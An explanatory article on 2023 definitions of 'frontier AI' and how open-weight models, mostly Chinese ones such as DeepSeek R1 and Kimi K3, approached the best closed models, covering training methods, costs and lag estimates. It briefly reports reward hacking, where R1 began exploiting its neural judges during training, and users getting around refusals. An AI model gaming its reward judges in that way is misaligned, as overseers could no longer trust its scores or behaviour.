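# Open-weight and Chinese models as a challenge to the idea of "frontier AI"

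## What did "frontier AI" mean in 2023, and who was thought to build it?

Frontier AI is a policy term for highly capable general-purpose AI models that could have capabilities dangerous to public safety. People also use it more loosely for the most capable models at a given time. The term became common in government documents in 2023, when a few American and British companies built the strongest models and mostly kept them on their own servers. Governments and companies designed the first rules and institutions for those few companies. Since then, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have come close to the best closed ones, and many of them come from China. How much of the original idea still applies depends on what the people who introduced it meant and assumed.

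### Models, weights and compute

Frontier AI models are foundation models, which developers train on broad data and people can then adapt to many tasks. Examples include the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for a 2023 summit, describes two stages of training. In pre-training, the model goes through millions or billions of documents, predicting each next word. Its predictions start out random and improve as it learns from its mistakes. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on smaller, curated datasets, to specialize it or to make it behave as the developer and its users want.

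Training changes a very long list of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights. They store what the model has learned, so a copy of the weights is for practical purposes a copy of the model.

A company with a closed model keeps the weights on its own or a partner's servers. Outsiders use the model through a website or a programming interface (API), and the company can monitor their requests, add filters, block accounts or withdraw the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on suitable hardware, fine-tune it and try to train away its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Many writers in 2023 called such models "open-source", although their developers usually withhold the training data and code.

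Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). More compute has tended to produce more capable models, but it is expensive. The UK government estimated that the most capable models of 2023 cost tens of millions of pounds to develop, and expected this to rise soon to hundreds of millions or even billions. Nearly all of the compute goes into pre-training, so someone who already has a pre-trained model can improve it for a small fraction of the original cost. This is one reason it matters who holds the weights.

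### The 2023 definition

In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have dangerous capabilities "sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Its examples were models that let a non-expert make new biological or chemical weapons, spread persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, carry out cyberattacks of unprecedented power, or evade human control. Its 24 authors came mostly from universities and think tanks, but they included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies with an obvious interest in the result. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager called suspicion about that interest healthy in their own summary of the paper, also titled *Frontier AI Regulation*.

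The definition says "could" because the paper wanted rules to apply before anyone knew whether a model was dangerous. It did not treat any deployed model as having such capabilities yet, but considered it prudent to assume that the next generation might. Narrow systems, such as one that only designs toxic molecules, fell outside the definition because more targeted laws suit them better. A capability counted as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raised the risk of harm over what people could do without it. Writers on AI policy now call this added risk "marginal risk". It is awkward to apply to open-weight models, since each capable model that becomes public shifts the baseline for judging the next one.

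Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons why such models needed rules of their own. One was that dangerous capabilities can appear without warning. As developers add compute and data, a model's average error falls smoothly, but particular skills, such as answering questions in Farsi, had appeared suddenly in larger models. Some researchers regard these jumps as an artifact of all-or-nothing scoring. Anderljung and colleagues replied that all-or-nothing outcomes are often the ones that matter, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. Users also find new abilities after release by giving a model tools or asking it to reason step by step.

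Deployment was another worry. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings that get around the refusals. Developers often cannot tell which requests are harmful, because that depends on context they never see.

The remaining problem, proliferation, is the most relevant to open-weight models. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars, but running a finished one costs far less, so many more people can misuse a model than can build one. Anderljung and colleagues described three ways capabilities spread: a developer publishes the weights, a competitor reproduces the result, or someone steals the model. Reproduction commonly took one or two years, though DeepMind built Gopher, which beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on a wide range of tests, about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. An outside group took two years to match DeepMind's protein-folding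 system AlphaFold 2 and publish the result. Leaks were quicker. The weights of Meta's first LLaMA model reached public websites within a week of their release to approved researchers.

The people who defined the category noted that open release was common and mostly unregulated, and they believed it could be an important public good because it lowers costs and lets academics study large models. But they asked for restraint with frontier models. They suggested that developers might hold back weights with potentially dangerous capabilities until they could show that deployment was safe, much as security researchers keep quiet about a software flaw until the vendor has a patch.

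Anderljung and colleagues sketched a regime with safety standards, reporting duties and some means of enforcement, possibly including licenses to deploy or even train a frontier model. A regulator who licenses training has to know which models count before they exist, but they admitted that nobody had a rigorous way to predict dangerous capabilities. They provisionally proposed using compute, so a regulator could start with foundation models trained on more than some very large amount, for example 10^26 FLOP, a figure that lawmakers later took up. They thought this was perhaps more than anyone had yet used, and that the compute alone would cost about $100 million or more.

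Training compute is a simple measure, a developer knows the figure while still planning the training run, and a company that can afford so much compute can afford to comply. But a fixed threshold becomes outdated as algorithms improve. The UK government cited research suggesting that better algorithms roughly halved the compute needed for a given performance each year. At that rate, a developer in 2026 would need about an eighth of the 2023 amount to reach the same level, and a fixed threshold would miss it. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a threshold that falls over time by formula. They also noted that a developer could publish the weights of a model trained below the threshold, and somebody else could train it further until the total went over. They tentatively suggested minimal requirements for the open release of models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold amount.

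### Two readings of "frontier"

In the summer of 2023, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and another Washington think tank held a series of workshops on the definition of "frontier AI". Toner and Fist, who summarized the workshops, pointed out that the term could mean two things. A relative definition covers models at or beyond the current cutting edge, so the category changes as the field advances. It can be narrow, including only unprecedented models, or broader, including some that trail a little. An absolute definition covers any model above a certain level of danger, and over time that comes to include models far behind the best. Anderljung and colleagues had used an absolute definition, though some of them preferred a relative one because a regulator could then decide whether the rules cover a model without first assessing how dangerous it is.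 Toner and Fist also thought a relative definition was a more feasible basis for rules. Because the path of the most advanced general-purpose models was uncertain, they wanted the rules to help governments see and understand how those models were progressing.

The choice made little practical difference while the same few models were both the most advanced and the most likely to become dangerous, but it matters a great deal for a model that matches the best closed one a year later. On the thin relative reading, that model is never a frontier model, whatever it can do. On the absolute reading, it is a frontier model if the one it matches was, and so is every later model of equal ability, whoever develops it.

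Official texts of 2023 leaned toward the relative reading but didn't fully settle on it. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) justified the summit's scope by the risks that models may pose, then defined frontier AI as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The voluntary commitments that seven companies made in July, published as the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), applied only to models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier, as marked by GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan. A company whose models trailed those could have signed without any of its models being covered. Two months later, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) instead covered models more powerful than each company's own current best, so companies behind the frontier would also have models covered if they signed.

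### A short list of companies

Officials had nearly the same companies in view whichever reading they used. In May 2023 the President and Vice President met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the seven July signatories, which were those four plus Amazon, Inflection and Meta. The original four then founded an industry body. Google's announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*, opened membership to organizations that develop and deploy models exceeding the most advanced existing ones, a criterion that, read literally, would admit very few. At the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November, ten governments and the European Union discussed the testing of new models with companies that the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic,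 Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. Only Mistral, which is French, came from outside the United States and Britain.

The wider summit was less exclusive. The UK government's guest list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes the Chinese government, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Tencent, along with Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which work on open models. China was also among the 28 governments that signed the summit's general declaration, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Bletchley Declaration signed at UK AI Safety Summit*. But no Chinese company or ministry took part in the statement on testing, the part closest to actual oversight. Chinese developers were already known at the time. Stanford HAI's *AI Spring* (2023) included ChatGLM, a Chinese-English chat model from Tsinghua University, in its roundup of the week in March when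 OpenAI released GPT-4.

With a short list of companies, outsiders can at least check whether each one keeps its commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored companies' public conduct against the eight White House commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. That average is modest given that the companies had volunteered, and the scores reflect only what they chose to disclose.

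### Four assumptions

This way of governing AI assumes that frontier developers are few, that regulators can find them by their compute, that cooperating governments can reach them, and that they keep control of a model after release. The founders stated only some of these assumptions.

Anderljung and colleagues expected their rules to apply to a "handful of well-resourced companies". The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) also expected only a few companies to have the resources to build frontier models, with open-source models improving behind them. The longer paper by Anderljung and colleagues listed the number of developers among its uncertainties. It said that if millions of actors could build such models, governments might do better to regulate their use and strengthen defenses against them. It did not work through the case in between, with perhaps a few dozen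 capable developers on several continents. That case is harder for governments because there would be too many developers to gather at the White House, but few enough that a regulator might still try to oversee them all.

Definitions of frontier AI relied just as explicitly on compute, and the people who proposed them knew this had faults. Toner and Fist added a practical argument for using compute. A few companies ran the large data centers where developers trained frontier models, so a government could require those companies to identify their biggest customers. Toner and Fist were unsure how long this would work, because heavy rules might push developers toward scattered or less advanced chips, or toward creative accounting, much as people split up bank transactions to stay below the $10,000 threshold for reporting in the United States.

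The proposals implied, without quite stating, that cooperating governments could reach every developer that mattered. Anderljung and colleagues saw the United States and Britain as natural leaders, with allies and partners joining over time. They worried that companies might move somewhere with looser rules, so they proposed regulating which models people in a jurisdiction can use, since companies want customers there. This works on a company that sells access, but much less well on one that releases its model as a free download. The paper discusses adversary governments as parties that might obtain a dangerous model, but hardly as hosts to the companies that build one. At Bletchley, governments similarly accepted a growing role in testing models developed in their own countries, in collaboration with others that had "aligned interests". The White House had consulted 20 governments on the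 July commitments, but not China's.

Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to keep control of their models after release. Developers would repeat their risk assessments, perhaps every three months, tighten restrictions if a model proved more dangerous than expected, and be able to withdraw it at short notice. They said that this might require withholding the weights, and that restricting or withdrawing a model may be possible only before it has spread. But they assumed, without saying so, that frontier developers would choose closed release. The White House commitments did not require it. Signatories promised to guard unreleased weights against hackers and insiders, but remained free to publish them, as Meta was already doing with Llama. A government could have made closed release a condition of a license to deploy, but only for developers within its reach.

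## How did open-weight models come close to the best closed ones?

Meta narrowed the gap first, by spending about as much as the closed developers and then releasing the resulting models. This mostly fit the 2023 view of frontier AI, since Meta was already on every list of frontier companies. Chinese developers challenged that view more. From late 2024, they reached similar results with far less computation and published their methods along with their weights.

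### Meta's Llama models

Meta announced LLaMA, a set of models with up to 65 billion parameters, on February 24, 2023, and gave the weights to approved researchers for non-commercial use. *LLaMA* (2023) reported that the 13-billion-parameter version outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3, which was more than ten times larger, and that the largest version was competitive with Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. Meta trained the models only on publicly available data, so a rival would not need a private collection of text to do the same.

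People outside Meta quickly found uses for the weights, whether they had them by permission or from the leak. In March a Stanford group fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. The resulting chatbot, Alpaca, cost less than $600 to make and gave answers that looked much like OpenAI's. Hobbyists got LLaMA running on laptops. In July, Meta released Llama 2 to everyone, three days before joining the White House commitments. The license allowed commercial use except by companies with more than 700 million monthly users. The largest version had 70 billion parameters and was well behind GPT-4.

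Llama 3.1 405B, released on July 23, 2024, came much closer to the best closed models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on it, reports that pre-training took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost 50 times as much as the largest Llama 2, and covered 15.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the model scored 87.3%, compared with 85.1% for an early 2024 version of GPT-4, 89.1% for OpenAI's newer GPT-4o and 89.9% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Llama scored 51.1%, GPT-4 41.4%, GPT-4o 53.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 59.4%. Meta described its model as on par with GPT-4 across a variety of tasks and close to the state of the art, which fits these scores.

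Meta built Llama 3.1 with fairly ordinary methods. Its engineers chose a dense design, in which every token passes through every parameter, because they expected it to train more stably than the alternatives. They attributed the model's improvement mainly to better data and more scale. Few companies could afford to copy that approach, so Llama 3.1 showed that a very rich company could give away a near-frontier model but left open whether a much poorer company could build one.

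### Chinese developers start from Llama's design

Llama's published design was useful even to companies that trained their own weights. Alibaba's first Qwen models, the Beijing startup 01.AI's Yi-34B and DeepSeek's first language model, all from 2023, followed it closely. A developer noticed that 01.AI had renamed two of Llama's components in Yi, and the company agreed to change the names back. 01.AI had trained Yi's parameters from scratch, which is the expensive part, so the people who took Yi for a copy of Llama were mistaken. The architecture Yi shared with Llama is only a plan for arranging those parameters.

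Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek, a small company in Hangzhou, in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he also ran. In 2024 DeepSeek moved from the Llama design to a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the model for each token. The idea wasn't new. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), from the Alan Turing Institute, traces it from Google's GShard of 2020 through Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, to a paper DeepSeek published in January 2024. It concludes that, in hindsight, the architecture of DeepSeek's next big model was not a surprise.

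### How DeepSeek-V3 kept training cheap

That model was DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released with its weights on December 26, 2024. It has 671 billion parameters, more than Llama 3.1 405B, but it uses only 37 billion of them to process each token. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek's own account, explains how this works.

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which relates a token to the ones before it, and a feedforward part, which holds most of the parameters. In most of V3's layers, DeepSeek divided the feedforward part into blocks called experts. One shared expert processes every token. A small router scores how well each of the other 256 matches the current token and picks the eight with the highest scores. The layer adds up the outputs of those eight, weighted by their scores, and the output of the shared expert. *Assembly of Experts* (2025), a later paper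 that modifies DeepSeek's models, points out that about one eighteenth of the model is active at a time. The router makes a new choice for every token in every such layer, so an expert is not a separate model for mathematics or coding, though popular accounts often describe it that way.

A router can easily send most tokens to a few experts, so the chips that hold the others sit idle and those experts learn little. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added an adjustable bonus to each expert's score, used only to choose the eight experts for each token. After every training step, the software slightly lowers the bonus for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. The weights on the experts' outputs still come from the original scores, so the correction does little harm to the model's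 predictions.

DeepSeek also saved computation by training V3 with less precise numbers. Developers commonly train with 16-bit numbers, but DeepSeek did most of V3's large matrix multiplications in an 8-bit format called FP8, which in theory doubles their speed. Because 8 bits cover a narrow range of values, if one number in a large block is unusually big, scaling the block to fit it squeezes the rest toward zero. DeepSeek therefore scaled small groups separately, 128 values at a time for the signals passing through the model and squares of 128 by 128 for the weights. It also found that its chips kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up 8-bit products, so it moved the running totals to higher-precision hardware after every 128 products. It left the most sensitive parts, including attention and the router, in the older formats. In trial runs on two smaller models, each trained on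 about a trillion tokens, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version. DeepSeek described V3 as the first proof that FP8 training works on an extremely large model.

Moving data between chips still slowed training considerably. V3 trained on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 processors, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China under American export controls, with slower links between chips. Because the experts sit on different chips, tokens have to travel between them, and at first moving data took about as long as computing with it. DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that moves one batch of data while another is being processed. V3 also stores a compressed record of earlier tokens, which saves memory when the model is running, and during training it predicts an extra token ahead, which helps it learn more from the same text.

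Each of these techniques is modest, but together they let DeepSeek pre-train V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in under two months, with roughly a tenth of the computation used to train Llama 3.1 405B. In DeepSeek's tests, V3 scored 88.5% on MMLU, slightly above GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It trailed Claude on harder science questions and on fixing real software bugs.

### How R1 learned to reason

In September 2024 OpenAI had already previewed o1, the first widely used reasoning model, which works through a problem in a long chain of written steps before it answers. OpenAI did not publish its method and hid the raw reasoning from users. DeepSeek released a rival, R1, on January 20, 2025. It published the weights under a license that allows almost any use, showed the reasoning in full, and described the training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

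DeepSeek began with an experiment called R1-Zero. It took the base version of V3, before any fine-tuning, and trained it by reinforcement learning, which makes a model's successful attempts more likely. The questions came from mathematics, coding and logic, where software can check an answer. In mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a set format so that a program could compare it with the correct one. In coding, a program ran the model's code against test cases. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and for keeping its reasoning between two markers, but did not grade the reasoning itself. It avoided using a second neural network as the judge because a model in training tends to find ways to raise its score from such a judge without getting better at the task.

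To turn rewards into updates, DeepSeek used group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method its researchers had published in 2024. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, 16 in R1-Zero's case. Each answer then gets an "advantage", which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

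Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, and the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, the model learns nothing from the question, so training needs questions that the model gets right only some of the time. The method also limits how far a single update can change the model, and applies a small penalty for moving away from a recent copy of it. An older method, proximal policy optimization, usually needs a second model about as large as the first to estimate an answer's likely score. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a lot of memory and computation.

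Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human contestants. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches without being shown how. DeepSeek highlighted a moment when the model started writing "wait" and going back over its steps. The company was more cautious about where the ability came from, noting that V3's training data already contained a lot of worked mathematics and code. The base model could therefore produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. DeepSeek's attempts at the same training on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters produced no meaningful improvement on AIME.

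R1-Zero was also unpleasant to use. It mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of reasoning, and it was poor at writing and general questions. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned the V3 base model on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning, which it made by cleaning up correct answers from R1-Zero.
2. It ran reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for staying in one language. This slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek accepted that for the sake of readability.
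3. It had the resulting model answer many questions several times, kept only the correct answers, and added examples of writing, factual questions and the like. This produced about 800,000 examples, on which it fine-tuned the V3 base model once more.
4. It finished with a further round of reinforcement learning, using checkable rewards for reasoning and neural judges for helpfulness and safety. It brought in the helpfulness and safety training only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model started to exploit the judges if this went on for longer.

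The results, with V3 alongside to show what the reasoning training added, were as follows.

| Test | V3 | R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics, %) | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems, %) | 90.2 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |
| LiveCodeBench (recent coding problems, %) | 36.2 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs, %) | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
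| Aider-Polyglot (editing code, %) | 49.6 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science, %) | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge, %) | 88.5 | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts, %) | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

DeepSeek had trouble using OpenAI's service from mainland China, so it took o1's scores from official reports, and the two models were not tested under identical conditions. Even so, the scores show that R1 matched o1 in mathematics and contest programming, where answers are easy to check, and trailed it in science, code editing and above all factual recall. Old test questions may also have been in R1's training data. On the 2025 AIME, which took place after R1 was trained, the model solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%. R1 scored slightly lower than on the 2024 contest, but the drop does not suggest that it had memorized the earlier answers.

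R1 also made it easy for others to build reasoning models. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models on its 800,000 examples, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Llama, and published those too. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. The distilled Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. When DeepSeek instead gave a Qwen model of the same size more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it scored only 47.0%. Even the smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9%, against 9.3% for GPT-4o, though GPT-4o was far better at most other things. So a group with modest resources could now get a decent reasoning model through distillation. DeepSeek thought going beyond the current level might still take larger base models and more reinforcement learning, which only well-equipped developers can manage.

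### What the $5.6 million paid for

V3's reported training cost became famous, and many people misread it. DeepSeek counted 2.788 million H800 GPU hours and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. Pre-training accounts for $5.328 million of that. Extending the length of text the model could handle cost $238,000, and the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turned it into a chatbot cost $10,000.

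The figure covers only the official training of V3. DeepSeek wrote that it excludes earlier research and trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries, and it is based on an assumed rental price, not on what DeepSeek paid for its hardware. If an H800 cost $20,000, which is probably low, the 2,048 chips alone would have cost about $41 million.

That figure also excludes R1. In a later version of the R1 paper, DeepSeek put the extra cost at $294,000, again at $2 an hour. Training R1-Zero took $202,000 of this, the final R1 $82,000 and producing the fine-tuning data $10,000. The total covers adding reasoning to an existing model, but not the cheaper experiments beforehand or the V3 base model.

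The $5.6 million is therefore a fair estimate of the cost of repeating the successful run for someone who already knew exactly what to do. It is a much poorer guide to the cost of becoming a company that can do it. The UK government's 2023 estimate of tens of millions of pounds covered a broader set of costs, so the two figures don't show how much more efficient DeepSeek was. The comparison with Llama 3.1 405B is better because it is between two training runs.

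### January 2025

The figure had been public for a month before markets reacted to it. In the week after R1's release, DeepSeek's free app rose to the top of Apple's American download chart. On Monday, January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing nearly $600 billion of its value, the largest one-day loss for any company at the time. Investors feared that if a good model could cost so little, AI companies would need far fewer chips.

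Cheaper training does not necessarily reduce demand for computation. It can also lead developers to train more and larger models, and reasoning models use a lot of computation each time they answer. Nvidia's shares rose about 9% the day after they fell, and by the summer they were above their price before the fall.

Commentators disagreed about what R1 meant for the competition. The investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, instead saw a victory of open models over closed ones, since DeepSeek had built on published research and then published its own. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in an essay that costs had been falling for years and that V3 was roughly in line with the trend. He thought the new development was that a Chinese company had been the first to demonstrate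 the expected savings.

Amodei and LeCun both had a stake in the matter, but their arguments were more compatible than they seemed in their public quarrel. If V3 was on the trend, and most of its ingredients came from open papers, the Western laboratories had no secret that kept others out. OpenAI complained that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs. If it had, the newcomers still depended on the leaders to some extent. Even so, the idea that only a few American and British companies could build such models was hard to defend after January 2025. A competitor would need a large base model, skilled engineers and thousands of chips, and some companies outside the West clearly had all three.

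### R1 was not an exception

Other Chinese companies soon produced surprising models too, which suggests that the first was not just luck or the work of one unusually good team. Alibaba released the Qwen3 family in April 2025. In July the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, which has a trillion total parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. Its architecture closely resembled V3's, much as the first Chinese models had resembled Llama. Z.ai, which grew out of the Tsinghua University group behind ChatGLM, followed with its GLM series and reached GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 in 2026.

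DeepSeek's next major model, V4, took longer, and people often confuse its release dates. DeepSeek (2026) published a preview, including the weights, on April 24, 2026. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek said it rivaled the best closed models, but conceded that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro knew more about the world. The final version of V4-Pro came out on August 13 through the app, the website and the API. A Reuters story of the same day, Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Releases Official V4 Pro Model as it Steps Up Expansion* (2026), gives its name as V4-Pro-0813. The release notice, also from DeepSeek (2026), lists improvements in agent tasks, where a model carries out a job over many steps. It does not mention new weights, so April is the relevant date for open weights.

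Between those two dates, on July 27, Moonshot published the weights of a still larger model, Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. The state news agency Xinhua, in Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), called it the largest open-weight model to date. Xinhua has reason to praise a Chinese model, but it also cited a ranking by an outside testing firm, Artificial Analysis, that put K3 third in overall intelligence, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Two days after Moonshot published K3's weights, Xinhua also reported that Alibaba had previewed a 2.4-trillion-parameter model, Qwen3.8, and promised to publish it. By October, according to ChinaTechNews's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026), newer models from Z.ai and DeepSeek had gained on K3 in industry rankings.

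Moonshot then launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, with about 3 trillion parameters, on October 23. That day, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Artificial Analysis had given it 55 points, three fewer than Claude Opus 5.5 but two more than Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which were tied. He wrote that no open-weight model had ranked so high against the closed ones before. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Moonshot had said it would publish the weights by November 4, after cutting data about hacking from the training. *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (TechNode, 2026) reported on November 5 that the weights were on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

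At least four Chinese companies have now built models worth comparing with the best closed ones, though a single index is a limited measure of ability and the leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released. This is close to the in-between case that Anderljung and colleagues left open in 2023.

### American releases and Meta's change of course

American companies also release open-weight models. A few days after the sell-off of January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told users that the company had been on the wrong side of history about open models. In August, OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. The larger has about 117 billion parameters and runs on a single high-end processor. OpenAI rated it close to o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models, so it was useful but weaker than the company's best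 models. Nvidia publishes the Nemotron series, often with much of the training data, which few other developers share. Amazon has released Ergo, and Google maintains its Gemma series of smaller models.

Meta, by contrast, moved toward closed models. In April 2025 it released two Llama 4 models, which got a cool reception, and previewed a much larger one, Behemoth, with about 2 trillion parameters. It never released Behemoth. That summer it reorganized its AI work around a new and very expensive team, and Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. The flagships of the Muse family, which replaced Llama, are closed, though Meta has published the weights of one Muse model, Muse Glimmer.

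At least five of the seven companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have since published the weights of at least one model, but all five now keep their strongest models closed. The American companies that could most easily build an open model as good as the best closed ones already sell closed models, so the strongest open models mostly come from China.

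### Why companies give weights away

In an open letter that accompanied Llama 3.1, Zuckerberg explained why Meta would spend millions of dollars on a model and then let competitors download it. Meta earns its money from advertising, so giving a model away does not undercut its main business, as it would for a company that mainly sells access to its models. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed technology, as Meta had depended on Apple's rules for mobile apps. If outside developers adopted Llama, they would improve the tools around it, and Meta could use the improvements.

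Nvidia's motive is simpler, because people who run open models need the chips Nvidia sells. Alibaba has a similar motive, because a popular free model brings customers to its cloud, where it rents out computing power. A modest open model helps OpenAI keep some developers who would otherwise use Qwen or DeepSeek.

Startups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot do sell access to their models, so they give up more by publishing the weights. But they can still earn money from a published model, because the largest ones are hard to run. A model with three trillion parameters takes up about 1.5 terabytes of memory even when compressed to 4 bits per parameter, so it needs at least 19 processors with 80 gigabytes each. DeepSeek's instructions for running the much smaller R1 were written for 16 H800s. Most customers will pay somebody to run such a model for them, and the company that built it is an obvious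 choice. Moonshot also had K3.1 Pro to itself for almost two weeks, because it opened paid access on October 23 and published the weights only in November. It charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half as much as Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 5.5. A rival host with cheaper computing power could still undercut the developer on its own model.

Openness also helps Chinese companies with foreign customers who would hesitate to send their data to a server in China, since they can run the model on their own machines. Openness has also made the companies well known. According to the Xinhua report, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, Singapore's national AI program built its latest regional model on Qwen, and Malaysia chose DeepSeek for a national AI system. Downloads are a loose measure of popularity because automated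 systems can fetch the same model repeatedly, but a government's choice of model is stronger evidence. Liang gave another reason for openness in a 2024 interview. He thought that a closed model offers only a temporary advantage in such a fast-moving field, and that a company's lasting strength is its team, which open publication helps to attract. Beijing also officially encourages openness.

These motives can change with a company's position. An open release brings a challenger attention and users, but mostly gives a leader's advantage to others. Meta grew more cautious about open releases as it spent more and competitors learned from Llama. Alibaba has released many models openly but kept several of its most capable Qwen models, sold under the name Max, on its own servers.

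## How far behind are they, and does a lag of months matter?

To measure a lag, researchers pick a score on a test, find the dates when the first closed model and the first open-weight model reached it, and subtract. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, on September 12, 2024. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 came out on January 20, 2025, and on several tests it passed scores that o1-preview had been the first to reach. The lag at those scores is 130 days, or about 4.3 months.

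R1's lag varied by test. OpenAI released the full o1 on December 5, 2024, so R1 was less than seven weeks behind on the mathematics tests where it slightly outscored o1. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, R1 had not caught up with o1, so the length of its lag was not yet known. A single estimate of the gap has to combine many results like these. Researchers do this in different ways, and their estimates for 2026 range from about two months to ten.

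### Counting back and looking ahead

One way to estimate the lag is to choose regularly spaced scores on each test, say every five percentage points, and measure how long after the first closed model the first open model reached each one. These delays are then averaged over many scores and tests. This works well only if the testers ran all the important models. If they skipped the first open model capable of reaching a score, the estimate will be too long. Luck can also lengthen it slightly, because the first model to reach a score is often one that happened to do unusually well, and testers usually run more closed models than open ones, so closed models get more chances at a lucky result.

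All these figures give the age of the closed models that today's best open model can equal. Policymakers usually want to know when an open model will equal today's best closed model, and nobody can calculate that until it happens. The average also leaves out closed models that no open model has matched yet. So if a closed developer makes an unusually large advance, the measured lag may not reflect it until an open model catches up, perhaps a year later.

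In the jump to reasoning models, R1 matched o1-preview on several well-known tests after four months, but no open model had matched o1-preview on a private benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks after eleven months. An average lag calculated at that point would have included the quick results and left out the slow one.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023, saw some of the largest jumps so far in two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI's later analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four to seven months before it. But those closed models predate the April jumps, and AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

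### Estimates from general indexes

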